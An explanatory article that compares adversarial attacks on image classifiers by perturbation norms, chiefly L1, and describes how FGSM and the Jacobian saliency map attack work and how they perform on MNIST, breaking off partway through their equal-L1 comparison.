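# Comparing adversarial attacks by the L1 size of their changes: few large changes or many small ones

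## Adversarial examples and ways to measure a change

An adversarial attack changes the input to a machine-learning model so that the model misjudges it, often by so little that a person would not notice. Most of the familiar examples are images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network takes one of them for a yield sign. Some attacks change a few of the input's numbers by a large amount each, while others change every number slightly. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, measures both kinds on one scale, so a tester can compare how much damage they do for the same total change.

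### What the gradient tells an attacker

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Each input is a list of numbers called features. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel. Colour images have three values per pixel, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 features. The classifier computes a probability for every class and outputs the most probable one.

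The computation depends on the model's parameters, and training sets their values. For an example whose correct class is known, a loss function measures how wrong the model's output is. A typical loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

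An attack runs the same procedure on the other set of numbers. As Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain in notes for an MIT course, the attacker holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and searches for a change to the input that raises the loss:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct class, $\delta$ the perturbation (the list of changes, one per feature) and $\Delta$ the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per feature. The sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that feature increases the loss, and its magnitude shows how much a small change to the feature affects the loss.

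Suppose a linear model scores the correct class as $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.1x_3$, and an attacker wants to lower that score. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by another 0.2. Lowering the third by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.01. If the attacker may change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the best attack changes each one by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score. The total reduction is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

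Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can defeat image classifiers. With $n$ features and an average absolute weight of $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though no feature changes by more than $\epsilon$. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a perturbation of 0.007 per feature, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

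Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and the gradient describes only the linear piece around the current input. The gradient becomes less reliable as the attack moves away from that input. Some attacks take a single step despite this error. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

Goodfellow and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input made by applying a small, deliberately worst-case perturbation to a genuine input, which the model then misclassifies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it similarly and adds that similarity to the original may be judged by a distance metric. The definition needs some such measure, because without one a photograph of a cat would count as an adversarial version of a photograph of a dog. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the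 wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. Few real attackers know this much. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks anyway is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's internals and typically can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

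An attacker who cannot see a model's gradients can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model instead. Papernot and colleagues started with 150 images of handwritten digits, had a remote classifier hosted by the company MetaMind label them, and trained their own network on those labels. They then made new images by shifting the existing ones in directions that changed the substitute's output, had MetaMind's classifier label these too, and retrained the substitute. After six rounds, they used the substitute's gradients to compute adversarial examples and submitted them to MetaMind's model, which misclassified up to 84.24% of them.

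Such an experiment yields two rates. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes a model misclassify, and in a substitute attack researchers usually measure it on the substitute. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that a different model also misclassifies. A high success rate on one model is weak evidence of a high rate on another. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier, the substitutes misclassified more than 98% of the adversarial examples at the setting they highlighted, but the target misclassified only 64% to 69%.

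### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

A perturbation large enough to replace the whole image will fool any classifier, so an attack's success rate means little without the size of its perturbations. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two families by how they handle size. Fixed-budget attacks are designed to do the most damage within a given size limit. Smallest-change attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

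The two families come with different statistics. For the first, researchers report the attack success rate at a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\text{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{I}(d_x \le \epsilon)$$

where $D$ is the set of test inputs, $d_x$ is the size of the successful perturbation found for input $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the second, they usually report the mean or median of the sizes $d_x$.

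Suppose an attack on five images finds successful perturbations of sizes 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 9. Its success rate is 40% at a budget of 1 and 60% at a budget of 2, and its median size is 2. If one paper reported only the 40% and another only the median, a reader could not tell that they described the same attack. Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by running each fixed-budget attack at several budgets and keeping, for every image, the smallest budget at which it worked. This gives a curve of success rate against size.

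The choice of $D$ also matters. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, count only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Cinà and colleagues, in their curves, count an input that the model already gets wrong as a success at size zero. MetaMind's digit classifier was 94.97% accurate, so under this second convention an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 5%.

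A successful attack proves only that a change of a certain size is enough, and a failed one may just be a poor attack. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then tested it with attacks that search for the smallest change, and these succeeded every time.

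### Four ways to measure the same perturbation

Nearly all of this work measures a perturbation with one of four sizes, three of which follow from one formula. For a perturbation with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the p-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. Setting $p = 2$ gives the L2 size, the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one. As $p$ grows without limit, the largest change dominates the sum, and the result approaches the L-infinity size, or peak change, which is the largest absolute change to any single feature. The L0 size is the number of features that changed, and it does not come from the formula.

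Take one perturbation that changes a single feature by 1.0, and another that changes ten features by 0.1 each.

| Size | What it measures | One feature changed by 1.0 | Ten features changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 1 | 10 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 1.0 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 1.0 | √(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 1.0 | 0.1 |

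The two perturbations have the same L1 size. The spread-out one has ten times the L0 size and a tenth of the L-infinity size. Its L2 size is also smaller, by a factor of about three, because squaring gives large entries extra weight.

These differences shape the attacks that people build. A limit on the peak change doesn't restrict how many features an attack alters, so there is good reason to alter them all. A limit on the number of features doesn't restrict the size of each change, so an attack can push the chosen features as far as they will go. Cinà and colleagues describe the four sizes, in the order L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, as producing sparse to increasingly dense perturbations. Carlini and Wagner, who use three of the four, acknowledge that none is a faithful model of human vision.

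Two papers can report different L0 sizes for the same perturbation of a colour image if one counts pixels and the other counts features. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 1 to the total. The same pixel adds 3 if features are counted, because each colour value is a separate feature.

### The valid range

All these sizes depend on the units of the features. Image files commonly store each feature as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A change of 1.0 then turns a black pixel white.

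Every feature of the altered input must stay between 0 and 1. No ordinary image file can store a pixel with a brightness of 1.3, which would be brighter than white, so a misclassification that depends on such a pixel is not evidence about images the model could receive. For a feature with value $x_i$, the change must therefore satisfy $-x_i \le \delta_i \le 1 - x_i$, which is known in optimisation as a box constraint. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05 but fall by 0.95. As Shirian and colleagues point out, the range alone prevents any feature from changing by more than 1, whatever the budget.

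The simplest way to keep values in range is clipping, which resets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. Clipping can make a perturbation smaller than the attacker intended. If the ten features in the table all start at 0.95 and the attack raises each by 0.1, clipping reduces each change to 0.05, and the L1 size drops from 1.0 to 0.5. Carlini and Wagner also found that clipping after every step can disrupt the more elaborate optimisation methods. They preferred to rewrite the problem using a new variable that can take any value but always yields a valid pixel.

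Storing pixel values as whole numbers also restricts attacks, mainly those that change each pixel very slightly. One step on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.004, and rounding erases any change smaller than half a step. An L1 size of 1.0 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 0.0013, a third of a step, so saving the image would restore the original exactly. The same total placed on one black pixel would survive rounding. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects the outcome at a peak change of 0.1, but their own attacks make much smaller changes, and they count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

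### Why the usual figures do not compare

Researchers normally report the size of a dense attack, which changes all or most features slightly, as its largest change to any one feature. For a sparse attack, which changes few features by large amounts, they report the number or share of features changed. Carlini and Wagner describe two early, widely used attacks in these terms: the fast gradient sign method, designed around the L-infinity size (the largest change), and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, designed around the L0 size (the number of features changed).

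If one attack fools a model with a peak change of 0.1 and another fools it by changing 50 features, the two figures can't be compared, because the first is a difference in brightness and the second is a count. Comparing two peak changes can also be misleading when the inputs have different numbers of features. Papernot and colleagues noted that the same peak change puts almost four times as much perturbation into a traffic-sign image with 3,072 features as into a digit image with 784.

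Comparing the two attacks requires a measure that depends on both how many features changed and by how much. Papernot and colleagues chose the L1 size and compared the attacks at equal values of it. The L2 size also depends on both, but under L2 the concentrated perturbation in the table is about three times as large as the other, while under L1 the two are equal. The choice of measure therefore determines how many small changes count as equal to one large change.

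## What the L1 norm counts and how to convert budgets

The L1 norm sets a fixed rate of exchange between few large changes and many small ones. If an attack changes $k$ features by the same amount $e$, the sum of the absolute changes has $k$ equal terms:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = k \times e$$

Halving each change lets an attack change twice as many features for the same L1 size. With an L1 budget of 12 and features that range from 0 to 1, an attack can raise 12 features from 0 to 1, 24 features by 0.5, or 1,200 features by 0.01.

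Attacks rarely change every feature by the same amount, but the identity still holds if $e$ is the average absolute change among the features that changed. A perturbation that changes one feature by 0.7 and two others by 0.1 each has an L0 size of 3, an average change of 0.3 and an L1 size of 0.9. The L1 size does not depend on which features changed, in which direction, or how unequal the changes were.

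### Bounds between L1 and the other sizes

Papers often report a perturbation's size in one norm only. This is rarely enough to work out its L1 size exactly, but it does give a range. If a perturbation changes $k$ features, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_1 \le k\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{k}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The L1 size is at least the peak change because the peak is one of the terms in the sum, and at most $k$ times the peak because none of the $k$ terms exceeds it. The L1 size is also at least the L2 size, because squaring the sum of the absolute changes gives the sum of the squared changes plus cross terms that cannot be negative. The upper bound in terms of the L2 size holds because the average of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average.

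The L1 size equals the peak change, and also the L2 size, only when a single feature changes. It reaches the upper bounds only when all $k$ features change by the same absolute amount. Most real perturbations fall in between.

When the valid range limits each feature's change to at most 1, the L1 size cannot exceed the L0 size, which is the number of changed features. An attack must therefore change at least 12 features to use up a budget of 12. It usually needs more, because most pixels are neither fully black nor fully white. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) calculates how many features the strongest single step changes when pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is slightly more than twice the budget, or just over 24 features for a budget of 12, because a random pixel has, on average, only half the range available in the direction the attacker wants.

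These bounds can be very wide. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 can have any L1 size from 0.5 to 27.7, since $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. A tester needs the perturbation to know its L1 size more precisely.

### Total and mean L1 size

Some papers report the total L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Others report the mean L1 size, which is that sum divided by the number of features in the input, including features that did not change. Both are called "L1", and on a large image they differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

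Papernot and colleagues used the mean L1 size, which they calculated by multiplying the change per feature by the L0 size. They expressed the L0 size as the share of features changed, so an attack that changes every feature has an L0 size of 1. In their example, an L1 size of 0.4 describes both an attack that changes every feature by 0.4 and one that changes 40% of the features by 1. On a digit image with 784 features, the total L1 size would be about 314 in both cases.

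Total L1 sizes are not comparable between inputs of different dimensions. Suppose someone enlarges an image from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels by replacing each pixel with four copies, and enlarges the perturbation in the same way. The picture and the visible change are the same, but the total L1 size is four times as large and the L2 size is twice as large. The peak change and the mean L1 size do not change.

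Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, turned this observation into a rule for setting budgets. For a given typical change per pixel, the p-norm of a perturbation grows in proportion to $n^{1/p}$, where $n$ is the number of features. They therefore propose

$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty \, n^{1/p}$$

where $\epsilon_\infty$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the input. For the L1 norm, this amounts to fixing the mean. They show that the rule keeps the average ratio between the size of the image and the size of the perturbation constant, and suggest that it could therefore correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. They did not test this on people.

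The rule suits perturbations that cover the whole image but is less natural for sparse ones. An attack that fully changes ten features has a total L1 size of 10 on any image, but its mean per feature is about 0.0033 for an image with 3,072 features and about 0.00007 for one with 150,528. The total is more informative if the concern is how many features an attacker must change. A paper can report either figure as long as it also gives the number of features, so that readers can convert between them.

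Shirian and Vadaei (2026) used both conventions in *Don't Waste the Noise*. In their main tests, they limited the mean L1 size to 4/255. This is a total of about 48 for CIFAR-10's colour images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, and about 2,361 for ImageNet's, which classifiers usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels. They also ran conventional L1 attacks with total budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for ImageNet. The main tests therefore allowed about 4 times as much total change on CIFAR-10 and about 39 times as much on ImageNet. They also capped the change to each feature, which the conventional attacks did not. Shirian and Vadaei warn that the gap between the two sets of results does not show the effect of the cap, because the budgets differ as well.

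### Customary budgets in L1 terms

Researchers have settled on usual budgets for each norm, but these may not be even roughly equivalent. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) give the usual values for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. For ImageNet, they used the standard L-infinity budget of 4/255 and chose 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

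The table converts these budgets into L1 terms. Croce and Hein report the 96.4 figure. The other values in the last three columns were calculated from the definitions for this comparison, not taken from the papers.

| Images | Budget | Largest total L1 size it permits | The same, per feature | Largest change to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 features) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 96.4 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
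| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 27.7 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, 12 | 12 | 1.0/255 | 1 |
| ImageNet (150,528 features) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 2,361 | 4/255 | 0.016 |
| ImageNet | L2, 2 | 776 | 1.3/255 | 1 |
| ImageNet | L1, 255 | 255 | 0.43/255 | 1 |

For an L-infinity budget, the largest L1 size is the budget times the number of features. For an L2 budget, it is the budget times the square root of the number of features. The valid range of feature values does not lower these maxima, because every feature can change by such small amounts in at least one direction.

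The usual L-infinity budgets allow a much larger L1 change than the usual L1 budgets do. A dense attack that uses its whole L-infinity budget has eight times the L1 size of an attack that uses its whole L1 budget on CIFAR-10, and more than nine times on ImageNet. If the dense attack fools more images at these settings, the reason may simply be that it was allowed to change the images more. However, the L1 budgets allow a larger change to any single feature, about 32 times the L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 and 64 times on ImageNet.

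Nobody designed these budgets to match. Croce and Hein note that researchers choose them so that none of the permitted sets contains another. For L1 and L-infinity, this requires

$$\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < n\,\epsilon_\infty$$

If the L1 budget on CIFAR-10 were 96.4 or more, it would permit every perturbation that the L-infinity budget permits, and a model that resisted all L1 attacks would need no separate L-infinity test. If the L1 budget were 8/255 or less, the L-infinity budget would permit every perturbation that the L1 budget permits. Convenience also affects the choice of budget. Croce and Hein chose an L2 budget of 2 on ImageNet partly because the models they tested still classified a reasonable share of images correctly at that level.

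The inequalities also show what the three budgets leave out. Croce and Hein restate a formula from their earlier paper, *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), for the smallest L2 size at which a perturbation can escape both the L1 and the L-infinity limit:

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{n-1}}$$

The perturbation that achieves this minimum changes one feature by the full L-infinity limit and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the others. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, its L2 size is about 0.22. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is more than twice that, so it includes perturbations that neither the L1 nor the L-infinity budget allows.

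### Effective support

The L0 size is a poor guide to how concentrated a perturbation is, because it counts a tiny change as much as a huge one. Shirian and colleagues use a measure called effective support:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

They add a very small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If $k$ features change by the same amount $e$, the formula gives $(ke)^2 / (ke^2) = k$, the number of changed features. If the changes are unequal, the result is smaller than that number and falls towards 1 as one feature's change comes to dominate.

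Suppose one attack changes one feature by 0.8 and 20 others by 0.01 each, while a second attack changes 20 features by 0.05 each. Both perturbations have an L1 size of 1.0, and their L0 sizes are almost the same, at 21 and 20. The first has a squared L2 size of $0.64 + 20 \times 0.0001 = 0.642$, so its effective support is $1/0.642 \approx 1.6$. The second has a squared L2 size of $20 \times 0.0025 = 0.05$, so its effective support is 20. The first perturbation is in effect a change to one or two features, which its L0 size does not show.

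Effective support is at least the L1 size divided by the peak change. A cap on the change to any single feature therefore forces an attack of a given L1 size to spread its changes over more features. An attack that uses an L1 budget of 4 under a cap of 16/255 must have effective support of at least 63.75.

Real attacks differ widely on this measure. When Shirian and colleagues ran an L1 attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a cap, the median effective support was 37 features out of 3,072. With a cap of 16/255 and the same L1 size for each image, it was 90. On ImageNet, which has 150,528 features per image, the medians were 215 without a cap and about 1,770 with a cap of 4/255. Even the capped perturbations were concentrated on about 1% to 3% of the features.

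Effective support does not depend on where the changes are. Twenty altered pixels give the same value whether they form a small patch or are scattered across the image.

### Nominal and realised size

All the conversions so far assume that a perturbation reaches its nominal size, the size the attack's parameters imply. Its realised size, the sum of the absolute differences between the original input and the final perturbed one, is often smaller.

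Clipping to the valid range is one cause of the gap between nominal and realised size, and it can shrink a dense attack far more than a sparse one. Suppose a digit image has 600 black pixels and 184 white ones, and a dense attack moves every pixel by 0.3. If half of the moves point out of the valid range, clipping cancels 392 of the 784 changes, and the mean L1 size falls from 0.3 to 0.15. A sparse attack that only brightens black pixels would lose nothing, so at equal nominal size it would have twice the realised size of the dense attack. This matters when interpreting Papernot and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of attack, because their formula multiplies two attack parameters and so gives a nominal size.

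The order in which an attack applies its limits also affects how much of the budget it uses. After each step, many L1 attacks move the perturbed input to the nearest point that satisfies the budget (projection). Older versions projected first and then clipped to the valid range.

Suppose two features start at 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 1, and a step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.4. Projecting onto the budget alone takes 0.2 off each change, leaving 0.8 and 0.2. The first feature can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches its maximum of 1, so clipping cuts the changes to 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.3. Projecting onto both limits at once gives 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 0.5. The older method of projecting and then clipping gives a smaller total because it reduces the second change to make room for a large first change, most of which clipping then removes.

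Croce and Hein proved that projecting first and clipping afterwards never produces a change with a larger L1 size than the exact projection does, and that under fairly weak conditions it produces a smaller one. On two CIFAR-10 models, switching to the exact projection strengthened nearly every attack they tried. Some earlier tests had therefore overstated models' robustness to L1 attacks, partly because the attacks could not reach every change their budget allowed.

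Some attacks fall only slightly short of their budget. Shirian and Vadaei measured average realised sizes of 3.91/255 to 3.97/255 per feature under a nominal mean budget of 4/255, a shortfall of at most about 2%. But the shortfall can vary between attacks and settings, and a capped perturbation might look more spread out only because it is smaller. Shirian and colleagues therefore checked their results by matching attacks on realised size.

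### Rounding to whole pixel values

Rounding matters if the altered image has to pass through an ordinary 8-bit file. Each changed feature must then change by at least 1/255 and at most 1, which gives a simple bound on the number of changed features:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le \|\delta\|_0 \le 255\,\|\delta\|_1$$

An attack that uses its whole L1 budget of 12 can change between 12 and 3,060 features, so it can change almost every feature of a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 255 can change at most 65,025 features, or 43% of the image.

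Whether an evenly spread budget survives rounding depends on the number of features. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 12 spread over all the features changes each by 0.996 of a step. Rounding makes this a full step, which raises the actual L1 size to 12.05. On ImageNet, a budget of 255 changes each feature by only 0.43 of a step, so rounding erases the whole perturbation. An evenly spread perturbation needs an L1 size above about 295 to survive there.

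Many experiments avoid the problem by passing the altered values directly to the model as decimals. Their results apply to attackers who can do the same, but someone uploading a photograph usually cannot.

### Features in different units

The L1 norm adds up changes as if one unit of change meant the same thing for every feature. This is true of stored brightness within a single greyscale image, but it may not be true between datasets, because researchers often rescale images before training.

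Papernot and colleagues rescaled their traffic sign images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but kept the pixel values of their digit images between 0 and 1. A change of 0.3 on a traffic sign was therefore 0.3 standard deviations, not 0.3 of the brightness range. They report that the total change at the same setting was almost four times as large for traffic signs as for digits, which is correct in the rescaled units. But if the standard deviation was a quarter of the brightness range, the total change in original pixel values was about 230 for a traffic sign and 235 for a digit. Shirian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by measuring every change in the original 0-to-1 pixel values and leaving any rescaling to the classifier.

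The problem is worse when the features measure different things. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income in dollars, age in years and number of accounts. One attack raises the income by $500, and another adds two years to the age and one account. Their L1 sizes are 500 and 3, so the change to the income looks far larger. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead, the same attacks have sizes 0.5 and 3, and the order reverses. The L0 size doesn't depend on the units, because it only counts the changed features. For the L1 size to be meaningful for such data, a tester has to put the features on a common scale, for example by weighting each change by how hard it would be for the attacker to make.

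## The fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack at equal L1 size

Every feature of a greyscale image is a brightness value on the same scale, so it makes sense to add up the changes. Researchers used such images for an early comparison of a dense and a sparse attack at equal L1 size. The dense attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same amount. The sparse attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes selected pixels by a large amount. Stronger L1 attacks have since appeared, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the researchers also concluded that testers should choose between the two attacks according to which kind of change is acceptable, and that advice does not depend on the age of the attacks.

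### How FGSM works

Close to the original input, a network's loss is roughly linear in the changes:

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \, \delta_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the input gradient's entry for feature $i$. If no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$, the sum is largest when every feature moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-line attack:

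$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack has one parameter, $\epsilon$. It computes the gradient once, takes one step and ends, whether or not the model misclassifies the result. To aim for a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the step rather than adding it.

Suppose three features have gradient entries of 0.8, −0.02 and 0, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. FGSM raises the first feature by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.1 and leaves the third alone. Both changes add 0.1 to the L1 size, but by the linear approximation the first adds 0.08 to the loss and the second adds only 0.002. FGSM changes both features equally because it was designed for a limit on the peak change, and changing the second feature by 0.1 does not increase the peak. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review,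 describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, which uses the gradient itself instead of its sign and so makes larger changes where the gradient is larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$. They reasoned that MNIST pixels are nearly all either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should still recognize the digits after shifts of that size, as human readers do. A shallow classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of deep network, got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the approximation is exact and FGSM is the most damaging attack possible within the peak limit. When logistic regression was used to tell 3s from 7s, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

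Because FGSM changes essentially every feature by $\epsilon$, its nominal mean L1 size per feature is $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the nominal total for a 784-pixel digit is 196. The actual size is smaller if the attacker clips the result to the valid range. This clipping is optional in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

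FGSM's main advantage is speed, since it needs only one backward pass through the network, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) therefore recommends it for tasks that need many adversarial examples, such as making one for every image in a training set. FGSM has also remained a common baseline, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still presents it as a simple way to attack image classifiers.

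### How JSMA works

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed JSMA to change as few features as possible. The attacker picks a target class $t$. The attack then looks for pixels that, when changed, raise the model's score for $t$ and lower its scores for the other classes.

It starts from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how fast each class score changes as each feature increases. The gradient that FGSM uses has one number per feature, but the Jacobian has one per feature and class. For feature $i$, let $a_i$ be the derivative of the target class's score, and let $b_i$ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other scores:

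$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency score of the feature is then

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel with $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = -3$ scores 6. A pixel with $a_i = 4$ and $b_i = -0.5$ scores only 2, because brightening it barely lowers the other classes' outputs. This version of the score finds pixels to brighten, and a version with the signs reversed finds pixels to darken.

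The class scores $F_j$ come from the network's last layer before it converts them into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues found that the conversion produces extreme derivatives, which made the saliency scores less reliable. Also, if the class scores were probabilities, they would always add up to 1, so $b_i$ would always equal $-a_i$ and the second half of the saliency score would add no information.

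Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pixels in pairs. It adds the two values of $a$ and the two values of $b$, then applies the same test to the sums. In an example from the paper, one pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$, and another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$. Each scores zero on its own, but their sums are $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$, which give a score of about 26.6.

The full attack on a digit repeats four steps:

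1. Compute the Jacobian at the current version of the image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available, and select the best pair.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount, and remove any that are now fully black or fully white from the search.
4. Stop if the model outputs the target class, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise, start again.

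The saliency map attack is greedy. It picks the best pair of pixels in each round and never undoes an earlier choice, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of pixels that would work.

An attacker chooses whether to brighten or darken pixels, how much to change each one and how many to change at most. Papernot and colleagues brightened pixels by 1, which turns any pixel white in one step, and found that smaller changes required more pixels. They set the limit at 14.5% of the image because a higher limit hardly improved the success rate. At two pixels per round, this allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

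### JSMA's original results

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, that classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attacks. JSMA produced the chosen classification in 97.10% of them. This measure is stricter than the usual attack success rate because it doesn't count images classified as some other wrong digit.

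Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The average rises to 4.44% when failures are included, because a failed attack keeps changing pixels until it reaches the limit. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, the successful perturbations had an average L1 size of at most about 32, or 0.04 per pixel.

That is about a sixth of the nominal L1 size of FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$. However, the two results come from different networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not look for the smallest $\epsilon$ that would work. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better JSMA is, though it suggests that an attacker with full access to a model can do a lot by changing a few well-chosen pixels.

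The number of changed pixels also varied widely around the average, depending on the digits involved. In a smaller trial, the researchers turned one example of each digit into all the others, with no limit on the number of pixels they could change. The easiest of the 90 attacks changed two pixels (0.26% of the image), and the hardest changed 108 (13.78%). In the large experiment, 1s and 7s were the hardest digits to produce, and 0s, 8s and 9s were the easiest.

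Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, though the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62% on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target. Most of a digit image is already black, so an attack that can only darken has far fewer pixels to choose from, which may also lower its success rate.

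### The difference in computing cost

JSMA took less than a second per image on a machine with a graphics processor. This is fast enough for an attacker with a handful of images, but it takes far more computation than FGSM. Each round requires at least two gradients, one for the target class's score and one for the sum of the others. An average successful attack takes about 16 rounds, so it needs at least 32 gradient computations, while FGSM needs one.

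The search over pairs adds computation that grows with the square of the number of features. A digit image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 4.7 million pairs of features, and an ImageNet image at the usual size has about 11 billion. An attacker could avoid this by scoring single features, but would often find none that met both conditions.

### The comparison at equal L1 size

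A few months later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, compared how well the two attacks transfer from one model to another. This was the first version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which also contains the attack on MetaMind's classifier. For the comparison, they trained their own target model to avoid sending so many queries to a remote service. The target classified 99.50% of the MNIST test images correctly.

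They then trained nine substitutes with different architectures, starting from 150 digit images that the target had labelled. One substitute shared the target's architecture and served as a baseline. They made adversarial examples on each substitute and measured how many the target misclassified.

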